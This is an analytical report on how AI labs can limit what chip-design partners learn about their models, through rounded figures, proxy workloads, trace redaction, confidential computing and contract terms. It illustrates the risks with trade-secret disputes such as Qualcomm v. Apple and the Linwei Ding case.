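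### How RAND's security levels treat architecture

RAND's 2024 report on securing AI models set out five levels of protection for weights against increasingly capable attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to insights in July 2026, after consulting 20 experts. The new levels supplement the protections for weights. A laboratory may reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

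RAND's examples of insights include mixture-of-experts architectures, low-precision number formats and methods of dividing the optimiser's data among chips. Designers of a training chip need to know about all of these, so by RAND's definition a routine co-design meeting can convey the kind of knowledge the new levels are meant to protect.

Insights are also harder to guard than weights, which a laboratory can keep on a few servers and which take time to copy because they are so large. The experts said that an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party could give away an idea as important as the transformer. They considered human sources, such as employees who talk too freely, the most serious threat. RAND mainly recommends dividing the knowledge among groups so that few people have all of it. This division is informal at the second level and uses formal compartments and technical enforcement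 from the third.

The scheme fits chip partnerships awkwardly because it deals with theft and leakage, whereas a laboratory shares information with its chip partner on purpose. The report warns about suppliers with access to sensitive information, and names cloud companies, contractors, and makers of collaboration software and security tools. It doesn't mention chip-design partners, although Amazon and Google would be covered as cloud companies. It describes the danger of an attacker breaking into the supplier, so it offers much less to a laboratory that worries about the supplier's own model team. It also leaves each laboratory to decide which insights deserve protection.

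Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers might already have many of the lower-level measures, but they don't grade individual laboratories. The fifth level is meant to protect against the most determined efforts of the most capable states. At that level, staff couldn't share protected insights outside approved buildings and networks, and the laboratory would keep separate supply chains for different compartments. Anthropic's frequent discussions with Amazon about chips for future models would be hard to continue under those rules unless Amazon's chip designers worked inside the same secure facilities.

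## How can a lab share less and still get a chip that suits its models?

A lab can withhold its weights, its data and most exact sizes from a chip partner and still get a well-proportioned chip, because the early design decisions need only rough figures. When the partner needs more, the lab can send a substitute program instead of the model, or run the tests itself with tools from the chip company. These methods work best for ordinary models, because a substitute that omits an unusual feature to keep it secret can lead to a chip that doesn't suit the real model.

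### Rounding the numbers

*MLCommons Chakra* (2026), by Sridharan, Badea and colleagues at Nvidia, Meta, AMD and other organisations, reports that cloud companies hesitate to share model details and often send a few chosen partners "spreadsheets with representative model parameters" under non-disclosure agreements. A lab can round each figure in such a spreadsheet, then widen it into a range that covers several models it might build.

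Rounding hides clues such as the factor of 61 in DeepSeek-V3's cache size, and it often costs nothing, because HBM comes in stacks of fixed size. Take the invented model that needs 327,680 bytes of KV cache per token. Suppose it has 400 gigabytes of weights and runs on eight chips, with 20 conversations of 100,000 tokens open:

400 GB + 20 × 32.8 GB ≈ 1,055 GB, or 132 GB per chip

With 36-gigabyte stacks, each chip needs four. If the lab had said "about 300 kilobytes per token", each chip would still need four. A range of 250 to 500 kilobytes would hide more, but a cautious chip team would plan for 500, which takes 175 gigabytes per chip and a fifth stack. The lab would then pay for 25% more memory than it needs on every chip.

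Even a wide range shows roughly where the lab is heading. The partner will also struggle to reproduce the workload from a spreadsheet, so it can't check its design against anything realistic.

### Public stand-ins

The lab can point the partner to a public model similar to the lab's own, which the partner can run and tune its design for. The lab privately compares the two models and sends corrections. The partner learns only which public model the lab chose and what the corrections were.

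The best-known public workloads are the MLPerf benchmarks, which the industry consortium MLCommons maintains, but they change slowly. *Mystique* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) lists MLPerf's training benchmarks, the newest of which dated from May 2021. MLCommons has since added large language models, but in 2026 Sridharan and colleagues still described MLPerf as slow to evolve. They also warn that hardware companies that take their parameters from public benchmarks can optimise too closely for them. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) tries to make benchmarks more adaptable by collecting records of what the chips did during standard workloads, so that engineers can calculate new measures later without rerunning the workloads.

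Open-weight models are usually better stand-ins for a lab's own models than benchmarks are, because new ones appear every few months. A chip team can learn a lot from one without a lab's help. Sridharan and colleagues simulated Mixtral 8x7B, an open mixture-of-experts model, on eight GPUs with three network layouts and links of 75 to 900 gigabytes a second. The layout with a central switch was generally the fastest, and the one with direct links between every pair of GPUs was the slowest. As the links got faster, communication time eventually stopped falling because delay mattered more than bandwidth.

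The corrections are the weak point, because they tell the partner exactly how the lab's model differs from the public one.

### Replaying a recorded run

Meta built a system called Mystique that automatically generated proxy workloads from real models written in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. An engineer added about ten lines of code to the model to record every operation in a single training step, the order of the operations, and the size and number format of their inputs. Mystique then discarded duplicates, rebuilt each operation from PyTorch's public functions and filled the inputs with random numbers. The result was an ordinary program that performed the same operations in the same order, with the same traffic between chips.

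The Mystique replay contained no weights, training data or original source code, but it included the sizes of the arrays, so a recipient could read off the hidden dimension as easily as from a kernel. Liang and colleagues said that Intel, Nvidia and AMD had already used Mystique in system studies.

On four models running on one GPU, the running time of Mystique's replay was within 2.5% to 9.8% of the original's, counting only the operations that Mystique could replay. PyTorch lets developers add their own operations, and Mystique needed someone to supply the code for those. In Meta's speech-recognition model, Mystique could replay 99.6% of the operations, but these accounted for only 75.7% of the running time. The real training step took 316 milliseconds and the replay took 229. A lab's custom operations are probably the ones it most wants to hide, so it would have to either hand over their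 code or accept a similar gap.

Liang and colleagues also replayed a recommendation model on 64 GPUs. The real model used 418.5 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth on each GPU, and the replay used 364.3, so a chip team that relied on the replay would provide 13% too little. However, the replay also ran more slowly, at 113.1 milliseconds per step instead of 102.5:

original: 418.5 GB/s × 0.1025 s ≈ 42.9 GB per step

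replay: 364.3 GB/s × 0.1131 s ≈ 41.2 GB per step

The replay moved only about 4% less data than the original but took longer, so a chip team would do better to take the amount of data from the replay and calculate the bandwidth from its own target speed.

### Chakra's execution traces

Meta and Georgia Tech started the Chakra project in 2023 to give such recordings a standard format, and MLCommons later adopted it. Chakra's execution traces are graphs in which each node is an operation and each link shows that one operation must wait for another. Every chip in a job produces its own trace. A lab can send the traces to a chip company, which can replay them on existing hardware or feed them to a simulator of a future chip.

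The working group has more than 40 members, according to MLCommons' *Chakra Comes of Age* (2026). PyTorch, Nvidia's NeMo toolkit for training large models, and the inference engine vLLM can now record the traces. Sridharan and colleagues report that an unnamed chip or system vendor used replays to find data transfers that could run in parallel, which doubled the performance of that part of the communication. The format is less mature for inference. Coutinho's 2026 conference presentation, *MLCommons Chakra*, lists support for KV cache operations as future work, although the group has already recorded some on a small scale.

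The group has also published a library of traces from GPT-3, Llama, Mixtral and DeepSeek models. The library shows that the format works, but it is little evidence that leading labs will share traces of private models, because all of these models have published architectures. Sridharan and colleagues name Meta and Google among Chakra's users, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

MLCommons says a software organisation and a hardware vendor can work together through traces without exchanging proprietary intellectual property. The claim is fair for weights, datasets and source code, but hard to reconcile with the contents of a full trace, which include most of what the earlier sections described as the architecture.

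| What a trace records | What a chip team uses it for | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Size and number format of each array | Matrix units, memory, number formats | Hidden dimension, attention heads, width of the experts |
| Which operations wait for others | Overlapping computation and data transfers | How the layers connect |
| Type, size and members of each data exchange | The network | How the lab splits the model across chips |
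| How long each operation took | Simulating the network | Roughly how much work each operation does |

Even a plain count of operations can reveal a good deal. Sridharan and colleagues publish the number of operations that each GPU performed while training several models. For DeepSeek's mixture of experts, they list 896 attention operations and 1,728 all-to-all exchanges, the kind of transfer that carries tokens to experts on other chips:

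1,728 ÷ 896 = 54 ÷ 28

A ratio just under two suggests that nearly every layer makes two exchanges for each attention operation, and the simplest fit is a model with 28 layers, 27 of them with experts. DeepSeek's 16-billion-weight model has 28 layers, and only the first has no experts. The engineer would still be guessing, because the number of exchanges also depends on how the lab runs the model. In the same table, Mixtral makes one exchange per attention operation in two runs and two exchanges in the other two runs. But the engineer would need only two of the thousands of numbers in a trace to make this guess.

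Inference traces can reveal a model's depth more directly. When separate GPUs handle prefill and decode, the trace shows one KV cache transfer per layer, so counting the transfers gives the number of layers.

### Removing detail from a trace

The lab can delete some of this before sharing a trace. In Chakra, the record of a computing operation can contain little more than its duration, or it can include the kernel's name and arguments. Durations are enough for someone designing a network, who mostly needs to know when each chip is ready to send and how much it will send. They are far less useful to someone designing the matrix units, because the time an operation takes on today's GPU doesn't show how long it would take on a different chip.

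The network designer still needs the sizes of the messages, and these can give away dimensions. Suppose a chip sends 393,216 bytes to carry 32 tokens in a 16-bit format:

393,216 ÷ (32 tokens × 2 bytes) = 6,144

The lab could disguise the hidden dimension by enlarging every message by a few per cent, but it would then have slightly faster links than it needs.

Liang and colleagues suggested another method, swapping a model's protected blocks for public ones with equivalent performance. This can mislead a team designing a new chip, because two blocks can take equally long on one chip and not on another. For example, a block limited by memory and a block limited by arithmetic might each take one millisecond on a GPU. On a chip with the same memory and twice the arithmetic speed, the first would still take one millisecond and the second would take half that. If the first were the real block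 and the second its public replacement, the team would overestimate how much the faster arithmetic would help the real model.

Researchers have discussed automatic ways of disguising traces for years. Meta (2023) planned to train a generative model that would produce representative traces and obscure the sensitive parts. A tutorial for ASTRA-sim, an open-source simulator of AI systems, lists hiding the details of customers' models as a requirement for co-design. Sridharan and colleagues (2026) name only one tool for this purpose, LayerDAG, which generates artificial traces meant to perform like real ones. They give no figures for how well it hides a model or how accurate its traces are. Some companies may have better tools that they haven't published.

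### Letting the lab do the testing

The chip company can share information with the lab instead. It publishes its instruction set, kernel language and compiler, and the lab writes and tests its kernels in private. Anthropic appears to work this way on Trainium, and Amazon has been making it easier for other customers to do the same.

AWS (2024) released a trial version of its kernel language, NKI, in September 2024. AWS (2026) declared it stable in April 2026 and added a simulator that runs on ordinary processors, so developers can write and debug a kernel without a Trainium chip. They can also read the source code of NKI's programming interfaces, which is less than the full compiler source that Amazon had also planned to open. *AWS to Open Source SDK for Optimizing AI Processor Performance*, a trade press article, reported that Amazon would start releasing NKI under an open-source licence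 in the first quarter of 2026.

This takes more of the lab's engineering time, since the lab has to do work that the chip company's specialists would otherwise do. It also has a drawback for the chip company, whose competitors can read the same documents.

Tools for an existing chip don't help a lab much in shaping the next one. For that, the lab would need a performance simulator of the proposed design. It could run its private models on the simulator and report only the conclusion, for example that the chip needs faster links between racks. The chip company, rather than the lab, would then be sharing its most sensitive plans. This might be acceptable for a company like Amazon, whose chips Anthropic has promised to use for a decade, but a company that sells chips to many labs would be giving its roadmap to all of them.

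A standard format for describing hardware could make such an exchange easier. Chakra's working group is developing one, called InfraGraph, which describes a system's processors, memory and network, as a trace describes a workload. A chip company could send a lab several candidate systems in this format, and the lab could simulate its own traces on each and name the best. The company could still infer something about the lab's models from that choice, but much less than it could from the traces.

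### Bug reports, complaints and requests

Even with good tools, the lab will sometimes need to ask for help, and every request reveals some information. If the lab reports a slow transfer and includes the message size, its chip partner can work out the hidden dimension by the same division as before.

A careful engineer can remove a lot from a bug report before sending it:

1. Try to reproduce the fault on an open-weight model. If that works, the report doesn't need to mention the lab's own model at all.
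2. Otherwise, cut the kernel down to the few lines that still trigger the fault, and replace the data with random numbers.
3. Rename the variables and functions, since names can describe a method. Liang and colleagues replaced the labels in one of their published figures for confidentiality.
4. Change the array sizes and check that the fault is still there.

This can take days, and the chip company's fix may not solve the original problem if the shortened program differs in a relevant way.

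Performance problems are harder to disguise than wrong answers. A slowdown may come from several kernels competing for memory or the network. A short program won't reproduce that kind of slowdown, so the lab may have to send a trace of the whole job. Feature requests are harder still to disguise, because even a general request, such as for faster selection from long lists, can point to selective attention in the lab's models. The lab could hide a real request among false ones, but the chip company might then devote chip area to a feature nobody uses.

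### Confidential computing

Confidential computing also gives labs some protection when their models run on a partner's machines. The accelerator contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When the machine starts, the chip uses that key to sign a report of the hardware and software running. The lab checks the signature before sending the key that decrypts its weights. The chip keeps the weights and code in protected memory that the machine's operator can't read, and it encrypts data that leaves.

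Nvidia introduced this mode with its Hopper GPUs and extended it to the links between GPUs with Blackwell. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on TPUs in sealed environments to keep users' data from Google's staff. It is not a sealed TPU that a customer such as Anthropic could rent for its own model. Trainium servers use Nitro, Amazon's system for isolating customers' machines, and Amazon says its staff cannot log in to them.

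The protection depends on who holds the keys. A lab that rents Nvidia GPUs from Google can rely on Nvidia's signature to keep Google out. With a TPU or a Trainium chip, the lab wants protection from the same company that designed the protection, so it has to trust that company's design and promises. The operator can still see how many chips a job uses, how long it runs and roughly how much power it draws. Encryption also slows data transfers somewhat.

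*SoK* (Yaluhin, 2026), a survey, compares protected hardware of this kind with other ways to run a transformer on private data, including computing on the data without ever decrypting it. The survey is about customers who don't want a cloud operator to read their prompts and documents. A lab could use some of the same methods to protect its weights, but none of them would help it design a chip, because a chip architect has to understand the workload, which these methods are meant to hide from the operator.

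A lab and a chip company could run the company's simulator on the lab's trace inside a sealed machine that releases only the predicted speed. The architects would learn if their design was slow, but not why, which they would need to know to improve it. Confidential computing is also poorly suited to testing the first samples of a new chip, because its protected mode prevents engineers from reading out the chip's memory.

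### When a substitute leads to the wrong chip

A substitute can be misleading even if its array sizes are right. Mystique's random inputs gave realistic timings for most operations, but not for lookups in the large tables that recommendation models use, where speed depends on which entries the model reads. Mixture-of-experts models may have a similar problem. In one example from Sridharan and colleagues, six tokens go to two experts each, and the eight experts receive 1, 2, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 tokens. If one GPU holds the first four experts and another holds the rest, the first gets eight tokens and the second gets four. A substitute that spread them evenly would send six to each and underestimate the load on the busier GPU by a quarter. With thousands of tokens, chance differences would largely even out, but the load would stay uneven if the model consistently routed more tokens to certain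 experts.

A substitute can also lose the timing of network traffic. Sridharan and colleagues tested a four-switch network with two types of traffic found in mixture-of-experts training, and each ran steadily on its own. When they mixed the two, the large transfers no longer reached full speed consistently, and some of the small ones finished very late, because the network's congestion control slowed them down too much. A chip team given only the total for each type of traffic would have had no warning of this.

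The largest errors probably come from choosing a stand-in of the wrong kind. Suppose a lab is secretly planning a model like DeepSeek-V3 and tells its partner to design for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model without experts. With eight-bit weights and conversations of 128,000 tokens, the two models need:

| | Llama 3.1 405B, the stand-in | DeepSeek-V3, the real model |
|---|---|---|
| Memory with one conversation open | 471 GB | 680 GB |
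| Memory with 20 conversations open | 1,726 GB | 851 GB |
| Weights fetched to write one token for one user | 405 GB | 37 GB |
| Weights fetched to write one token each for 32 users | 405 GB | about 430 GB |

If the lab serves one long conversation at a time, the stand-in gives the chips about 30% too little memory and eleven times the bandwidth they need for the weights. If it serves 20 conversations, the stand-in gives them twice the memory they need. The weight traffic is nearly right for a batch of 32 users, assuming tokens are routed to experts at random. So the partner can't tell how wrong the stand-in is without knowing the lab's serving patterns, which the lab may also want to hide.

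The network would be wrong in any case, because Llama has no experts to send tokens between. A team designing for Llama might have chosen a torus like Trainium2's instead of a switched network like Trainium3's.

The lab could correct most of these errors by telling its partner that the model is a mixture of experts, with roughly 37 billion active weights out of 670 billion and about 70 kilobytes of cache per token. These rounded figures are enough to size the memory without revealing the number of layers, the number of heads or how the experts connect. But the partner could infer from them that the lab has a way to make the cache about seven times smaller than Llama's. DeepSeek has published its method, so the partner would now learn little from this. Before publication, the partner would have learned that such a method existed and that the lab trusted it enough to build a chip around it.

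## What do contracts and staffing rules add, and where have they failed?

Even a partner that receives only rounded figures learns something, and only contracts and staffing rules can limit how it uses that information. Such limits work fairly well for files, because copying a file usually leaves a trace, but badly for the facts that matter most in chip work, which an engineer can remember and use without anyone noticing. AI labs and chip companies keep almost all of their terms private, so the best evidence comes from standard practice in the chip industry and from lawsuits.

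### Who owns what

In a hypothetical case, a lab tells a chip company that its next model will use selective attention, and the company's engineers design a circuit that quickly finds the highest-scoring entries in a long list.

Development contracts usually separate background from foreground intellectual property. Background is what each company already had or develops on its own, and each normally keeps it. Foreground is what they create during the project, and they have to negotiate who owns it. They often divide it by subject, so the chip company would own the selection circuit and the lab would keep its attention method. But this doesn't stop the chip company's own model developers from using the circuit.

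Joint ownership gives the lab less control than it might expect, because under US patent law each joint owner can use an invention without the other's permission and without paying, unless they agree otherwise.

The standard customer agreement for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets Amazon use customers' suggestions about its services without restriction. Anthropic presumably negotiated its own terms for Trainium. A smaller lab that asked for a chip feature under the standard agreement would have no say over what Amazon did with the request.

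### Limits on use

A confidentiality agreement normally allows the recipient to use information only for a stated purpose, so the wording of that purpose matters. If the purpose is "designing the next Trainium", Amazon's model developers can't use what the chip team hears, but if it is "improving Amazon's products", they arguably can, because Amazon's Nova models are products.

These agreements also usually exempt information that the recipient already knew, that becomes public, or that the recipient develops independently. The exceptions are reasonable, since no company would agree to avoid an idea that everyone else can use. But if another lab published a method like selective attention, as DeepSeek has, the chip company could use it freely. Independent development is also hard to disprove when the chip company's researchers read the same papers as the lab's.

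Confidentiality obligations often end after a fixed term, commonly three to five years. Chips take so long to develop that a five-year obligation starting at the first design meeting could expire while the chip was still in use.

### What engineers remember

Some agreements contain a residuals clause, which allows engineers to use whatever they remember without notes, as long as they didn't memorise it on purpose. Microsoft has included one in its standard confidentiality agreement. Companies that work with many partners like these clauses because otherwise every engineer who had seen one partner's plans would be a legal risk on the next project.

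A residuals clause poses little risk to a lab's weights, since nobody can memorise 671 gigabytes of numbers, but it could expose nearly everything of value in an early chip forecast. An engineer can remember without notes that a lab expects to cut its KV cache by a factor of ten. If a lab shares only a few rounded ratios to protect its architecture, those ratios are also the easiest form of the information to remember.

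The lab can refuse the clause or exclude its model plans from it. Anthropic and Amazon haven't disclosed whether their contracts contain such a clause, and neither have OpenAI and Broadcom.

### Named engineers

A lab can also insist that only named engineers receive its information, and it may bar them from working on competing models until some months after the project ends. The lab then knows whom to ask if something goes wrong, and the engineers know someone is paying attention.

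These lists tend to grow because the architect who hears about selective attention has to explain the circuit to the people who will lay it out, test it and write its compiler support. For Trainium3, the list would probably have to cover Alchip's engineers as well as Annapurna's. It is harder to decide whether to include managers. Peter DeSantis runs both Amazon's chip team and its model team, and might reasonably want to know why an unusual circuit deserves space on the chip.

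These rules also burden the chip company, because few engineers are good at both kernels and model design, and the company won't want to keep its best ones away from its own models for a year.

### Knowledge already built into a chip

When a development contract ends, each company normally has to return or destroy the other's documents. But this doesn't remove circuits from chips that are already in data centres. The chip company will also want a permanent right to reuse the design, because it builds each generation from the last. A good idea could therefore stay in a chip family long after the partnership that produced it has ended.

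IBM's work on game consoles shows how jointly developed technology can reach a rival without anyone breaking a contract. In 2001, Sony, Toshiba and IBM began developing a processor together, which Sony later used in the PlayStation 3. During that work, IBM agreed to design the processor for Microsoft's rival console, the Xbox 360, and based it on a version of the same core. According to a book co-written by David Shippy, an IBM engineer who led the core's design, the partners' contract allowed IBM to sell the technology to others, but Sony doesn't seem to have expected IBM to sell it to Microsoft before the joint chip was finished. IBM's staff kept the Microsoft work secret from Sony and Toshiba engineers in the same building. The Xbox 360 went on sale a year before the PlayStation 3.

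Sony had helped pay for a core that its main competitor used. A lab with an implementation partner such as Broadcom, which also works for Google and Meta, has reason to ask for a clause that bars named rivals from using the design for a set period.

### What Anthropic's filings show

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must file certain important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Rijo went through the exhibits to Anthropic's October 2026 filing. The 33 listed exhibits include five financing agreements with AWS, Broadcom and Google, and a lease for chips, but no agreement to design chips together. Such an agreement may well exist, because a company generally has to file a contract made in the ordinary course of business only if the company depends heavily on it.

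Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did file. SEC rules allow this for information that a company treats as private and that isn't material to investors. According to Rijo, the missing items include the price of each pod of chips, the revenue targets that unlock Google's money and the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's. A competitor could learn about Anthropic's costs and growth from these, but little about its models.

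The largest of the financing agreements is with Broadcom, which will accept up to $42 billion in debt notes instead of cash rent for chips. Anthropic warned in its filing that this loan creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). The loan probably helps protect Anthropic's secrets, since Broadcom will want its borrower to do well.

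Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports that Amazon has no board seat at Anthropic and can't send an observer, so it can't learn about Anthropic's plans through board meetings. It also reports that Anthropic can cancel its cloud contract only if Amazon commits a material breach, but doesn't specify whether misusing Anthropic's technical information would count as one. If it does, Anthropic has a powerful threat, because Amazon could lose the rest of the contract over a single proven misuse. If it doesn't, Anthropic could end up suing Amazon for stealing its ideas while still paying it billions of dollars a year.

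The partners' own filings reveal little about their contracts or staffing rules. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended November prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed that year. Both parties named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Alphabet referred to Anthropic as "a private company", and Broadcom's quarterly report called it "our customer". Companies this reluctant to name each other are unlikely to publish the rules their engineers work under.

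### OpenAI's agreements with AMD and Cerebras

When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy AMD's chips, it announced that the companies were "sharing technical expertise to optimize their product roadmaps". The rules for that sharing are presumably in their supply agreement, which AMD (2025) did not include in the exhibits to its report to the SEC. The exhibits were the press release, an agreement on registering shares, and a warrant that gives OpenAI the right to buy AMD shares. The warrant is hard to interpret alone, because any term it doesn't define has the meaning given in the unpublished supply agreement.

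Under the warrant, OpenAI earns the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, the first of which comes when it deploys its first gigawatt of AMD chips. AMD offered the warrant to encourage large purchases, but it might also lead OpenAI to disclose more. OpenAI will profit if AMD's chips improve and its shares rise, so it has a financial reason to give AMD's designers good advice.

OpenAI's arrangement with Cerebras, which makes very large chips for fast inference, works in the other direction. The companies plan to design future OpenAI models to suit Cerebras's hardware, and OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of it, according to Converge Digest's *Cerebras Files for IPO with Wafer-Scale Alternative to GPUs* (2026). Dividing ownership by subject is awkward here. If a Cerebras engineer suggested changing a layer so that it ran faster, OpenAI would own the change as an improvement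 to its model, but Cerebras would want to suggest it to other customers too. Since March 2026, Cerebras has also sold its inference service through AWS, whose owner, Amazon, builds competing models.

### Why people are the hard part

Engineers who work inside a partner's team learn more than any document contains. In the FTC's study of cloud partnerships, one company said such employees were the main way it transferred technology. A confidentiality agreement covers them, but it can't easily separate a lab's secrets from the skill an engineer gains by working there. For example, an engineer might spend a year speeding up a lab's mixture-of-experts model and learn that overlapping the computation with the network traffic saves a third of the time. The lab and the engineer might disagree about whether that is a secret or part of the engineer's experience.

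Engineers also change jobs. Richard Ho worked on Google's TPUs before he led OpenAI's hardware programme, and Anthropic will presumably hire experienced chip designers for its own chip. California, where many of these companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Its courts have also refused to block a move solely on the grounds that the new job would make it hard to avoid using the old employer's secrets. A lab there can sue a former employee who takes or uses its secrets, but usually can't stop a kernel engineer from moving to Nvidia.

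Rijo reports that Anthropic employees will lose a new class of stock, Class E, if they join a competitor. The penalty looks weak, because Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the stock carries no economic rights and carries votes only on certain limited matters. Anthropic probably designed the rule to stop competitors' employees from voting on its affairs.

Lawsuits over departing chip engineers usually concern files. In 2022, Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos, accusing engineers who had left Apple for Rivos of taking confidential documents about Apple's processors. The 2024 settlement provided for a search of Rivos's systems for Apple's information, which could find documents but not what the engineers remembered. No court decided whether the accusation was true.

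Requests for new chip features can reveal a lab's plans even if nobody leaves and everyone is honest. An outside lab that wants a large feature would probably have to explain what it is for, and perhaps show results from a model that uses it, much as Google's own researchers need experiments to justify one. The more important the feature is to the lab's plans, the more the lab has to reveal to get it. Once the company publishes the chip's instruction set, competitors can also see the feature, though not why the lab wanted it.

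### Qualcomm's accusation against Apple

In 2017, Qualcomm sued Apple in a California court over the software for Qualcomm's modems, the chips that connect phones to mobile networks. Apple had a licence to see and use the software under certain conditions. Qualcomm claimed that Apple had broken those conditions and had refused a proper audit of its use of the software. For example, Qualcomm alleged that Apple had copied an Intel engineer into an email asking Qualcomm for highly confidential information. Intel had also become a modem supplier to Apple in 2016.

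In September 2018, Qualcomm made a more serious accusation, alleging that Apple engineers had repeatedly given Intel Qualcomm's source code and technical logs to help Intel improve its competing modems. Apple contested the case. In April 2019, the companies settled all their lawsuits against each other. Apple paid Qualcomm an undisclosed sum and took a six-year licence, and Qualcomm agreed to supply it with chips again. No court ever ruled on whether Apple had given Qualcomm's secrets to Intel.

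In Qualcomm's account, its secrets leaked through Apple, a customer that worked with two competing suppliers. AI labs are in the same position. Mint reports that Anthropic told investors its ability to run models on four families of chips "took years and significant investment to build". Its engineers know Trainium's instruction set and a great deal about TPUs, so they could tell Google what Amazon does better, or use the best ideas from both in Anthropic's own chip. Amazon and Google therefore have secrets at risk too. This probably gives Anthropic some protection, because a supplier that misused its plans would risk Anthropic misusing the supplier's secrets in return.

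The case also shows the limits of an audit clause. Qualcomm had a right to inspect how Apple used its software, and the companies went to court over that right.

### Valeo's case against Nvidia

Valeo, a French car-parts company, and Nvidia were working on a parking-assistance system for the same car maker. Valeo supplied the ultrasonic sensors and Nvidia the software. During a video call in 2022, an Nvidia engineer who had previously worked for Valeo shared his screen to give a presentation. When he closed the presentation, the people from Valeo saw source code and recognised it as theirs.

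A German court convicted the engineer in 2023 of offences involving Valeo's trade secrets and fined him €14,400. The conviction doesn't establish that Nvidia did anything wrong. Valeo sued Nvidia in California later that year, alleging that the company had used the stolen code and saved itself years of development. Nvidia had told Valeo's lawyers that it had no interest in the code and had acted promptly to protect Valeo's rights. The lawsuit was still going on in 2025, apparently without a verdict against Nvidia.

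This case is closer than Qualcomm's to what an AI lab might fear, because a chip company allegedly got the information through someone it had hired. But Valeo found out only because the engineer left the code open on his screen in front of people who recognized it. They would have seen nothing familiar if he had rewritten it from memory.

### Linwei Ding and Google's TPU secrets

Linwei Ding worked on Google's supercomputing data centres as a software engineer. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential information into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the design of TPUs, the software that lets the chips work together, and a network card Google had designed for its AI systems. While still at Google, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

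US prosecutors charged him in 2024. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage (theft intended to benefit a foreign government) and seven counts of stealing trade secrets. This is the only one of the three cases in which a court has decided the main accusation.

Ding had access to the material as a Google employee, not through a partner. He took secrets about chips and the systems around them, and the charges didn't concern the architecture of Google's language models. Still, his case shows how hard theft can be to notice. Google has strong security and controlled both the files and the laptop, yet the uploads went on for about a year. A lab is much less likely to notice misuse of its information inside another company.

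### Whether an architecture has leaked this way

There doesn't seem to be a public case of a lab's model architecture leaking through a chip partner. That is only mild evidence that it hasn't happened, because a lab would have trouble finding out.

A lab can't recognise its own idea in another company's model unless it can see how the model works, and Anthropic can't look inside Gemini or Nova. Even if a former employee told Anthropic that one of them used a method similar to its own, the other company could claim independent development, and quite often this would be true. The delay makes copying even harder to prove, because a remark in a design meeting in 2026 might affect a model released in 2028, and by then someone else might have published the idea.

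Suing is also unattractive for the lab. In California, a company claiming trade secret theft has to identify the secret with reasonable precision before it can demand the other side's documents. The court can keep the description from the public, but the opposing lawyers and their experts would see it. The lab would also be suing a company that supplies its computing power, so it might prefer to settle privately, in which case the public would never hear of the dispute.

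A lab could try to make leaks easier to trace by giving each partner slightly different figures. If it told one company that its next model needed 70 kilobytes of cache per token and another that it needed 76, a leaked number might show which company it came from. This would help with a leaked spreadsheet but not much with a chip, because designers round memory to whole stacks and both figures might lead to the same amount. It wouldn't help trace the general idea that such a small cache is possible.

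If a leak of this kind ever becomes public, it will probably be because an employee changes sides and recognises an old employer's idea at the new one, or because a regulator or court obtains internal documents for some other reason.
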